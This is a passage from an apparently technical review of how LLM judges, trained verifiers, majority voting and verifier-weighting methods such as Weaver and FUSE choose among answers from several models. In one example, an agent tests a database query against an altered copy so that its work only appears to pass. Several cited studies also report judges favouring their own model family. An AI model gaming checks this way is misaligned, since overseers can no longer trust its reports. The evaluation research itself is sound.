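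Programs can handle some less exact tasks if they are written separately for each topic. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports that programs written for individual search topics matched human relevance ratings about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. This approach loses some of the advantage of reusable checks, but it costs less than 50 cents per topic.

### Labelling answers versus choosing among them

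Pezeshkpour and Hruschka test only whether the checks label answers correctly. They mention reranking several answers as a possible use but don't try it. A set of checks only accepts or rejects each answer, so it can't choose between two that pass. Using it as a selector would require a second rule, such as taking the passing answer from the most accurate model.

In their test closest to practical use, GPT-4.1 ran the best checks on a draft and revised it before answering. Accuracy rose by 17.0 points on IFBench, 6.6 on AIME (four problems), 3.9 on LiveCodeBench and 1.6 on ComplexFuncBench. The search had used the same questions and the same model, and they did not compare these results with GPT-4.1 reviewing its draft without the checks.

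Programs can choose between answers by scoring them. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 scoring programs for each of five datasets of paired answers, then combined the votes of the best 8 to 21. The programs picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for GPT-4.1 as a judge. When the researchers used programs written for one dataset on another, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average, but they had first used labels from the new dataset to refit the thresholds and reselect the best programs.

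The labels in these datasets are preferences, and the programs score features such as readability, structure and specific detail, which a fluent wrong answer can also have. Huang, Qiu and Sala acknowledge that the programs may fail on complex reasoning. Some programs gave extra points for bullets and numbered lists, which would favour any model that uses a lot of formatting. After a coding agent removed these bonuses, the share of verdicts that changed when one answer gained decorative formatting fell from 23.1% to 13.7%. But the decorated answer's win rate rose slightly, from 48.9% to 53.3%, so being able to read and edit a program doesn't guarantee that an edit will remove its bias.

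## Asking an untrained language model to judge instead

A team can prompt an existing language model to judge the answers instead of training a verifier or writing checks. This takes no labelled answers, and the judge can't have overfitted to particular generators' mistakes because nobody trained it on them. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a biomedical question-answering system in which such a judge replaced a majority vote. The judge reads the question, the retrieved evidence and every model's answer, scores each answer for correctness, faithfulness to the evidence and completeness, and then picks one or combines several. The developers wanted a judge because it can penalise made-up claims that a vote would miss.

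The judge may come from the same family as one of the models it is judging. Some answers will then resemble what the judge would have written, and may repeat mistakes it would have made. Several studies find that judges favour such answers, while others find no effect. In a direct test on patches from three companies' models, choosing patches with a judge solved only seven more tasks out of 500 than using the best single model.

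### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* covers 37 open models and nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and competition mathematics to general knowledge. One model solves a problem. Another model, or the same one, then reasons about the solution and calls it correct or incorrect. The study measures how much this helps by the verifier gain:

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}$$

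Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If a model solves 60% of problems and the judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions, the gain in precision over 60% depends on how many wrong solutions the judge accepts.

| Per 100 solutions | Judge accepts 30% of wrong ones | Judge accepts 60% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 12 | 24 |
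| Precision | 81.8% | 69.2% |
| Verifier gain | 21.8 points | 9.2 points |

The gain estimates what resampling can achieve, where the solver keeps trying until the judge accepts a solution. The estimate can be far too high if some problems are much harder than others. For example, if the solver always succeeds on 60 problems and always fails on the other 40, the first judge still has a calculated gain of 21.8 points, but resampling achieves nothing because the solver never finds a right solution to the 40. Still, in experiments with 144 pairs of solver and judge and up to ten attempts per problem, pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, so the measure seems fine for comparing judges.

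On average, models gained least from judging their own solutions, a little more from judging those of other models in the same family, and most from judging those of models in other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own solutions. The study suggests this is because they had already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

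Judges helped most in mathematics and logic, where checking a solution can be easier than finding one. They helped less with factual questions, which take about the same knowledge to check as to answer.

Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong solutions written by themselves or by other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. The study attributes this to models favouring solutions that resemble their own. To test this, it measured how similar the solutions from each pair of 12 models were on the same problems, using numerical summaries of the text. The judge accepted more of the solver's wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more similar. This held for both the 24 pairs from the same family and the 108 pairs from different families.

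These comparisons don't hold the solver fixed, though. Strong Qwen3 judges come from a family whose other models are also strong, while the other families include many weaker models. If strong models' errors are harder for any judge to spot, a Qwen3 judge will seem too lenient towards its own family even if it is unbiased. The similarity result has the same problem, since two strong models will often produce similar solutions just because both are right.

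The study also never has a judge choose among different models' solutions. With resampling, one solver produces all the candidates, so leniency towards that solver can't favour one candidate over another, as it can in a mixed pool. Suppose model A is related to the judge, model B isn't, and exactly one of them has answered correctly. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from either, but 60% of A's wrong answers and only 30% of B's. The system returns the accepted answer, or picks at random if the judge accepts both or neither. It will choose correctly 80% of the time when A is right, but only 65% of the time when B is right. If A is the best model in the pool, the system will miss some chances to correct A's mistakes. If A is a weak model, the system will sometimes choose its wrong answers over better models' right ones.

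### Strong models' errors are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) directly tested how the generator's strength affects a model's ability to judge its solutions. They had 15 models judge one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

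Some of this difference could arise because the judge and the stronger generator are both Qwen models. But nearly all the judges caught fewer errors in all three subject areas as generators got stronger. The generator's strength therefore probably explains some of what *When Does Verification Pay Off?* attributes to resemblance between judge and generator.

Weak models' solutions often contradict themselves or contain other obvious errors. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result reads like a correct solution.

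A judge that rejects only 17% of wrong solutions helps very little. If a generator is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts every right solution and 83% of the wrong ones, 82.8% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of less than 3 points. Zhou and colleagues found the largest gains for weak to medium generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

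Judges tend to miss the strongest model's errors, which makes it harder for them to choose well from a mixed pool. A team can avoid the weak models' errors by always using the strongest model, so a judge can do better than that only by detecting when the strongest model is wrong.

Judges also reject correct solutions, especially to hard problems. They often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so their own mistakes lead them to reject correct work. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the wrong rejections they examined on hard problems.

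### Scores instead of verdicts

Most selection systems choose between two accepted answers by asking the judge to score each one, but the scores often tie. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The answers came from two sizes of Llama model under different instructions. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of the compared pairs tied.

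GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. As with the trained predictors in earlier sections, much of the apparent skill came from telling prompts apart. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. This measure is easier to do well on than the share of the gap recovered, which starts from the best single model.

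Asking GPT-5 to choose the better of two answers was much more effective. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that it captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, the set included 500 very easy pairs, and the advantage did not hold in every stricter test with four candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) likewise reports that judges of research agents were worse at finding the one sound piece of work among several flawed ones than at comparing pairs. Some of that drop is inevitable, since each extra candidate adds another chance of error.

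Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, get finer scores from the same judge. Before a language model prints a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could print. An ordinary judge keeps only the most likely one. If it gives one patch a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another patch 90% and 10%, it prints 5 for both. The averages are 4.6 and 4.9, so the second patch wins. Kwok and colleagues average over several criteria and repeated runs as well:

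$$r(x,a) = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,\,k}\;\sum_{s} s\,P_{c,k}(s)$$

Here *x* is the task and *a* is the record of an agent's attempt. *C* is the number of criteria and *K* is the number of runs. *P* is the probability that the judge prints the score *s* for criterion *c* in run *k*. The standard settings are three criteria, eight runs and 20 possible scores. For coding agents, the criteria are whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs show no signs of failure.

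In one example, two attempts to speed up a database query both appeared to work, but one agent had tested its query against an altered copy of the database. An ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt in 12 of 100 runs and tied in the other 88, so breaking ties by coin flip would have made it right about 56 times. Averaging the possible scores by their probabilities favored the correct attempt in 69 runs on the same scale and 77 runs on a 20-score scale, with no ties. The probabilities therefore contained useful information.

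Some of the reported improvements are less clear. Some models, such as GPT-5.5, don't provide their probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues passed GPT-5.5's written analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does, and used Gemini's averaged scores. On pairs of attempts from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.1%. But GPT-5.5's own scores had tied on 10.9% of pairs, and the test apparently counted ties as failures. If so, breaking the ties at random would have raised GPT-5.5's accuracy to about 80.4% without Gemini.

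### Choosing among three models' patches

Kwok and colleagues then tested their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a mixed pool of patches. For each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, the pool had one patch from each of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, all running in the same scaffold.

| | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% |
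| Patch chosen by the judge | 78.2% |
| Oracle | 84.4% |

The judge therefore recovered

$$\frac{78.2 - 76.8}{84.4 - 76.8} = \frac{1.4}{7.6} \approx 18\%$$

of the gap, or seven issues. Opus 4.5 failed on 38 issues that at least one of the other two models solved. The judge must have picked up some of these and lost some issues that Opus had solved, but only the difference is known. If it won 15 and lost 8, for example, chance could easily explain the result.

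The pool also seems well suited to exposing a family bias, because the judge and one of the three generators are both Gemini models. Kwok and colleagues don't say how often the judge chose each model's patch or how often each choice was right. A bias towards Gemini 3 Flash could have led the judge to choose the wrong patch for some of the remaining 31 issues, but there may have been no bias. Running the same test with a judge from a fourth family would help show whether there was one.

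The paper's other benchmarks used several attempts by one model. On Terminal-Bench, the judge chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 and raised accuracy from an average of 83.1% to 86.5%, which is 38% of the way to the oracle's 92.1%. On the mixed pool, the judge got 25% of the way from the three models' average of 76.1% to the oracle. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ and the gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to about three of its 89 tasks.

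TestGRAD, which runs tests on the patches, recovered 58% to 64% of the gap on the same benchmark with a different pool of agents. This suggests that reading about a patch, even many times, is a poor way to judge it compared with running it.

### Whether judges favour their own family

The 2026 studies of this question have conflicting results. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues) and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues) found clear favouritism. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* reports mixed results. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, *CAREBench* and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin) found little or none.

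| Study | Judges and material | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awuni and colleagues | Four open families, pairs of chat answers | Judge from the author's family against other judges, same answers | All families favoured, by 3.4 to 8.4 points |
| Ansari and colleagues | Eight current models, answers to doctors' questions | Author as judge against the other seven, same answers | Own answer ranked 1.22 places higher |
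| *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories* | Gemma, Llama and Qwen, feedback on stories | Judge from the author's family against other judges | Gemma +3.8 points, Llama +2.6, Qwen −2.8 |
| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* | Answers from three generators | Judge's scores against human scores and outside judges | No detectable effect |
| *CAREBench* | Three frontier judges, child-safety test | Failure rates under each judge | No strong pattern |
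| Żatuchin | Five models from 2023 and 2024, choosing between human and model text | Own model's text against other models' text | +1.9 points, possibly zero |

Awuni and colleagues show that a judge's favouritism towards its own model family is better measured by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from the other judges. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1%. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 points. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mostly measures how good the family's answers are. By that method, Qwen appeared biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, because Yi's weaker answers hid its bias.

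No judge in this experiment scored its own answers, so the effect extends to other models in the judge's family. It also remained when the researchers controlled for which answers people preferred. Familiarity is a likely cause, since words in an answer from the same family were on average about twice as predictable to the judge as words in an answer from another family. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Predictability alone doesn't show whether an answer is correct, so the untrained judge seems to be responding to a model quirk.

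Ansari and colleagues used much newer models and found that they differed widely in how much they favoured their own answers. The eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers only 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, but the gap could hardly have been larger, because the other judges already ranked those answers second on average and Claude ranked them first on at least 95% of the questions.

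A system that used Opus 5 to choose from this pool would therefore return Opus 5's own answer nearly every time, so it would perform almost exactly like Opus 5 alone but would also have to pay for the other seven answers. Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't prevent this. The average bias was 1.24 places with the models' names hidden, and it fell slightly, to 1.15, when Ansari and colleagues revealed them.

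Some of the measured bias is probably poor judgement instead of favouritism. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with those of three stronger judges. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own answers 41.7 points too often, while the much larger 14-billion-parameter version did so only 2.1 points too often. But a judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time, which looks like a strong bias if that answer is nearly always worse. Random picking could also explain the apparent bias of the two Qwen models in the medical study, whose answers came last. It can't explain the results for Opus 5, because random errors would have pushed its excellent answers down the ranking.

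The null results are weaker evidence about mixed pools than they appear. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between a human-written description and a model-written one. All the models strongly preferred model-written text, but a preference they all share wouldn't affect a choice among models. The experiment could detect an own-model effect of five points, but it included only one pair of related models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it provides little evidence about whether models favour their own family. Żatuchin discloses a competing interest, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. *CAREBench* found an exception to its null result when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone, but Gemini was also the least stable judge.

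Many judges probably favour their own model family on open-ended answers, though how much depends heavily on the judge. It is less clear whether they do so when answers are simply right or wrong. The medical study has no doctors' verdicts yet, so nobody knows how many of the favoured answers were worse. Żatuchin cites a study by Guey and Bougault that used a program to decide which answers were valid. It found no self-preference in four mid-range model families, though it could have missed effects of up to 13 points. Another study Żatuchin cites found that when strong judges prefer their own answers on such tasks, it is mostly because those answers are right.

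### Why trained predictors seemed to have no such bias

These results are compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that a trained predictor gains almost nothing from judging answers written by the model it is built on. Their experiment measured how well a predictor separates one generator's right answers from its wrong ones. Favouritism can raise the scores of both equally, which leaves this separation unchanged.

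Suppose a judge adds 0.10 to the score of every answer from its own family. Its within-model AUROC stays the same because that family's answers keep their order. But in a mixed pool, a wrong answer from the family that would have scored 0.65 gets 0.75 and outranks another model's right answer at 0.70. So a model can favour its own answers without being especially good at telling which of them are correct.

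Favouritism also lowers the verifier gain, because a judge that scores everything higher accepts more wrong answers. This may partly explain why judges gained so little on their own family's solutions in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, even if they could rank those solutions just as well as other families'.

Training on labels should reduce the problem. If a predictor built on Qwen scores Qwen's answers too high, lowering those scores to match the labels reduces the training loss. An untrained judge never gets this correction. Xiao's predictor has low calibration errors, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by having the same model choose from the same mixed pool before and after training.

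### Labels and cost

Training usually makes a model of a given size a better judge, as it did for Xiao's predictor and the patch verifier R4P. But GPT-5, a much larger untrained model, judged patches slightly better than R4P. In practice, the choice is often between a small trained verifier and a large untrained judge.

Kwok and colleagues report a similar result in robotics, where the judge decides which of two videos shows more progress on a task. Their method, using an untrained 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, was right 87.4% of the time. RoboReward-8B, trained on about 45,000 episodes, reached 81.4%, and Robometer-4B, trained on about a million comparisons, reached 78.8%. The untrained model was several times larger and judged each pair eight times. With a single run, it reached 81.5%, about the same as RoboReward-8B.

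Untrained judges may also work better on new kinds of task. Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues built a system for questions about images, also called VERDICT but unrelated to the document classifier. Three prompted models check each reasoning step against the image, the preceding logic and the question. A step counts as sound if all three give it high scores and roughly agree. On six benchmarks, the system never lowered accuracy and raised it by up to 5.95 points, while every trained verifier in the comparison lowered accuracy on at least one benchmark. The test varied the tasks but not the models that produced the answers.

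An untrained judge needs no training labels, but it can be expensive to run. With three candidates, Kwok's method compares three pairs on three criteria, with eight runs each, for a total of 72 calls per issue. Each call includes two full records. If those records were as long as the ones Han and colleagues measured for the DeepSWE agent, the method would use about 7.4 million tokens per issue, at least four times as many as TestGRAD used. Providers usually charge less for text that a model has recently read, however. R4P and Xiao's predictor take about a second or less per answer.

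The simplest way to reduce family bias is to use a judge from a family that isn't in the pool, but if the pool already contains the strongest families, the remaining judges may be too weak to catch the best model's errors. Rewriting all the answers in one style also helps. When Chen and colleagues did this, the base Llama-3.1-8B model's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But when answers are either right or wrong, rewriting them could introduce or remove errors.

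A team that wants to know whether its judge is biased still needs labels, because it has to compare how often the judge accepts wrong answers from each generator. To reliably tell a 30% acceptance rate from a 60% one, it would need about 40 wrong answers from each generator. To tell 30% from 37%, a difference about as large as the average bias that Awuni and colleagues measured, it would need about 700. A generator that is right 90% of the time produces 700 wrong answers in about 7,000 attempts, and the team would have to label all of the attempts to find them. Xiao and colleagues used about 10,000 labelled answers per generator to train their predictor, so checking an untrained judge for a small bias can take almost as many labels as training a verifier.

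## Voting, weighting several verifiers and merging answers instead

A majority vote returns the answer that most models gave, so it needs no verifier or judge. This works well when models make different mistakes, but current models make many of the same ones. Weighting the scores of several verifiers works much better, but the weights depend on the model that generated the answers, so new models are a problem for this method too.

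### Majority voting and shared errors

Suppose three models are each right on 70% of questions and their errors are independent. At least two of them are right on

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 78.4\%$$

of questions, so voting adds 8.4 points. If the three models always fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers, the vote is right 70% of the time, like each model alone. Weak members can also drag a vote down. With one model at 90% and two at 60%, all independent, the vote gets 79.2%, well below the best model.

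*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, while a majority vote got 84.3%, or about 19 fewer questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models averaged 74.6%. If their errors had been independent, a vote among 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time, so most of the vote's shortfall comes from shared errors rather than from the weaker models.

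When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one model missed may inflate this figure, because a single model always agrees with itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

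Using models from different developers helps only a little. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a much larger effect, with agreement about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since accurate models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. But if the pattern is mostly real, the most accurate models, which are the most desirable ones to pool, also share the most errors.

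In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured shared errors among 38 newer models on ten benchmarks. On their scale, 0 means two models give the same wrong answer no more often than chance predicts, and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models averaged about 0.14, whether their answers to open-ended prompts were similar or different in meaning. This figure understates the problem for voting, because the correction for chance removes agreement on wrong options that most models tend to pick, and those shared errors also make a vote less accurate.

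How the models write was more informative about which ones share errors. Tieman and Markou ran pairs of answers through a compression program, which needs less space for two texts that share patterns, and adjusted for how often each character occurs. Shared errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most shared patterns and 0.086 for those with the fewest. The relationship is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and meaning, but it has the same direction on all ten benchmarks. Someone choosing models for a vote could measure these shared patterns without any labels.

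### Correct answers in the minority

More voters don't solve the problem. If any two voters' errors have a correlation of γ, then according to *Odds Law* (2026), *n* voters are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. With γ at 0.25, 15 models are worth 3.3 independent models, and no number of models is worth more than four.

*Odds Law* also proves that a vote among very many models still fails on questions where something the models share, such as a misconception in their training data, makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose each model has an 85% chance of being right on four fifths of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, so it is right 70% of the time overall. A large vote gets the first group right and the second group wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%. But with 15 models, at least one is right on about 79% of the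 questions in the second group, if their errors within that group are independent. A verifier that always picked a right answer when there was one would score about 96% overall.

Voting among one model's repeated answers can also lower the chance of a right answer on hard questions, because it favors whichever answer the model gives most often. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting among a small Qwen model's answers to 198 science problems raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems.

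A verifier can choose a correct answer that only one model gave, because it doesn't count how many others agree. If four models skip a necessary subtraction and answer 48, and a fifth correctly answers 33, a vote returns 48, but a verifier that detects the missing step returns 33. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for many agents reaching the same wrong answer through similar reasoning, and proposes checking the reasoning instead of counting the answers. However, a verifier that makes the same mistake as the majority will score 48 highest.

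A vote can give better models more weight. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, cite a classic result that if voters are independent and their accuracies *p* are known, the best weight for each is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A model that is right 90% of the time then has a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker models to outvote the stronger one. Such a vote can beat the best single model, as it narrowly did for Nee and colleagues, but it gives every answer from a model the same weight, however good the reasoning is.

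### Weaver: weighting verifiers by how often they agree

The same idea works better for verifiers, which do look at each answer. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 existing reward models and LLM judges in a system called Weaver. None of the 33 is very reliable, and their success rates at picking answers differ by up to 37.5 points. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose one as follows:

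1. It puts all the verifiers' scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and turns each score into a vote to accept or reject.
2. It drops verifiers that accept or reject almost everything, unless nearly all the answers really are right or wrong.
3. It estimates how accurate each remaining verifier is from how often the verifiers agree.
4. It combines the votes into a probability that each answer is correct and returns the answer with the highest probability.

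The third step sounds impossible without labels, but a simplified case shows how it works. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and verifiers A, B and C are equally good at recognising right and wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, two verifiers with accuracies *a* and *b* agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Suppose verifiers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 62%, and B and C on 59%. The only accuracies for A, B and C that fit are 90%, 80% and 65%, or 10%, 20% and 35%, respectively. Assuming that most verifiers are better than chance rules out the second set. A can then outvote the two weaker verifiers, because if it accepts an answer that B and C reject, the odds that the answer is correct are 9 × 0.25 × 0.54, or about 1.2 to 1.

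Weaver solves a more general version of these equations, in which verifiers can be better at spotting right answers than wrong ones. It needs some labels to estimate the share of correct answers and to set the thresholds for accepting an answer. Labels for about 1% of the questions, or five to ten questions, may be enough. In one of the paper's comparisons, average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed threshold, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%.

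The independence assumption is weak because two reward models built on the same language model may make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement and makes both look more accurate than they are. Voting among language models has the same problem when their errors are correlated.

Weaver's main result is an average of 87.7% on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. A single answer from Llama 3.3 70B averaged 68.4%, a majority vote among the 100 answers 72.2%, and the oracle 91.9%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini averaged 86.7% with one answer. Weaver recovered 82% of the gap between a single answer and the oracle, but all the answers came from one generator, so the result doesn't show whether Weaver can beat the best model in a mixed pool, which is harder.

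Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Weaver beat an unweighted average of the same verifiers by 2.4 to 10.1 points, depending on the dataset. Its lead was almost 19 points over an unweighted average of the ten reward models that rank highest on RewardBench, which scored 69.1%, but those models are a poor set of verifiers for these questions. Most of the improvement over voting therefore comes from scoring the answers, and a smaller part from weighting the verifiers.

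Scoring 100 answers with 33 verifiers takes 3,300 verifier runs per question. To reduce this, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined probabilities. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for scoring by 99.97%, or by about 97% when generating the 100 answers is included. The small model is a learned verifier like those in earlier sections, but it was trained on Weaver's estimates instead of correctness labels. Both its training and test answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, so the result doesn't show whether it works on another model's answers.

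### FUSE: weights without labels

Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, removed the remaining labels. Their method starts from two assumptions:

- More than half of the verifiers are better than chance.
- Any three verifiers make independent mistakes, once one knows whether the answer is correct.

The second assumption is weaker than independence among all the verifiers at once, but it still often fails for language models. FUSE therefore measures how badly it fails. Let Σ<sub>ij</sub> be the covariance of two verifiers' verdicts, which is how much they rise and fall together, and let T<sub>ijk</sub> be the corresponding quantity for three verifiers. If the assumption holds, the ratio

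$$\frac{T_{ijk}}{\Sigma_{ij}}$$

depends only on verifier *k*, whichever pair *i* and *j* one takes. FUSE tries different thresholds for turning scores into verdicts and keeps those that make the ratio vary least. It then estimates how often each verifier accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, calculates the probability that each answer is correct from every group of three verifiers, and averages these probabilities. Finally, it fits a weighted combination of the original scores to the averages and returns the answer that this combination scores highest.

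Lee and colleagues ran FUSE on Weaver's data and on two harder sets. One has 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with 50 answers each from Gemini 3 Pro. The other has 123 problems based on shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 50 answers each from a Qwen3 model. The table's first column averages their results on the four datasets from Weaver's headline figure.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B, four datasets | Humanity's Last Exam | Olympiad shortlist |
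|---|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 68.4% | 52.1% | 53.3% |
| Majority vote | 72.1% | not reported | 57.7% |
| Unweighted average of verifiers | 83.0% | 51.4% | 63.8% |
| Weaver, with labels for 5% of questions | 86.2% | 51.2% | 62.1% |
| FUSE | 86.3% | 54.3% | 63.8% |

FUSE matches Weaver on Weaver's own data without any labels, and an unweighted average of the verifiers' scores is only about three points behind. Weaver's average accuracy is lower here than its headline 87.7% because it scored 66.4% instead of 72.1% on the science questions. A majority vote got 47.4% on those questions, so Weaver must have chosen a correct answer that lost the vote on at least 19% of them. Because voting failed in their tests, Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised rule can recover such answers, but FUSE is unsupervised and recovers many.

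The results on harder questions are much weaker. Lee and colleagues left out questions from Humanity's Last Exam that Gemini never answered correctly, so the oracle would score 100%. FUSE's 2.2-point improvement, about 14 questions, closes less than 5% of the gap to the oracle. The seven verifiers included GPT-5.2, which scored 53.5% alone. Weighting can't do much when none of the verifiers can tell right answers from wrong ones. On the olympiad problems, FUSE only matched the unweighted average. Lee and colleagues explain that the nine verifiers there were about equally good and made nearly independent mistakes, so equal weights were already close to ideal.

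### Whether a new generator needs new weights

In principle, the weights in Weaver and FUSE depend on the generator. They reflect how well each verifier judges that generator's answers, which varies because stronger models' errors are harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found. The share of correct answers also varies between generators, and Weaver uses that share to set its thresholds.

Outdated weights can make a system choose the answer that is less likely to be correct. In the example with three verifiers, A accepted an answer that B and C rejected, and the answer had about a 55% chance of being correct. If A's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on a new model's answers, that chance drops to 24%, but a system with the old weights will still choose this answer over one with a 50% chance.

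Re-estimating the weights takes little work compared with training a verifier. Weaver needs scores for a batch of the new model's answers and the right answers to a few questions. FUSE needs no labels and can refit itself on every question. Lee and colleagues point out that refitting protects it from shifts in the data, while a fixed small scorer like Weaver's would remain vulnerable. They tested this on new kinds of question by taking Weaver's labels only from the science questions and testing on a mix of five datasets. FUSE's lead with an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator grew from 4.3 to 6.8 points. Both papers fit the weights to each generator they test, so they don't show how much accuracy old weights would lose on a new generator.

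A mixed pool causes two further problems for FUSE. First, refitting it on a single question requires many answers to that question. Lee and colleagues used 50 to 100. Eight models with one answer each provide too few, so the system would have to combine data from many questions. Second, several verifiers may give high scores to one model's style. Their scores for that model's answers would then agree for reasons unrelated to correctness, and FUSE could treat this agreement as a sign of accuracy.

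### One model's surprise at another's answer

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a single untrained model as the verifier, but don't ask it for a verdict. The second model reads the answer, and the system records how probable it found each token (a word or part of a word). For an answer with *T* tokens, the main measure is the perplexity:

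$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

Here *p*<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the second model gave to token *t* after reading the question and the earlier tokens. Suppose the question is when the United States entered the Second World War. If the second model gives the four tokens of a correct answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the perplexity is 1.18. If the answer ends in 1942 instead of 1941 and the last probability is 0.01, the perplexity rises to 3.5. High perplexity is a sign of error. The measure detects confident mistakes, which the first model's own probabilities can't reveal. A second measure, CME, is the second model's average uncertainty about the next token, regardless of which token the answer contains.

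The table gives average AUROCs for detecting one generator's errors, over pairs of small models.

| Benchmark | Generator's own uncertainty | Second model's surprise (CMP) | Second model's uncertainty (CME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.727 | not reported |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 0.732 | lower than the other two | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA, no source text | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

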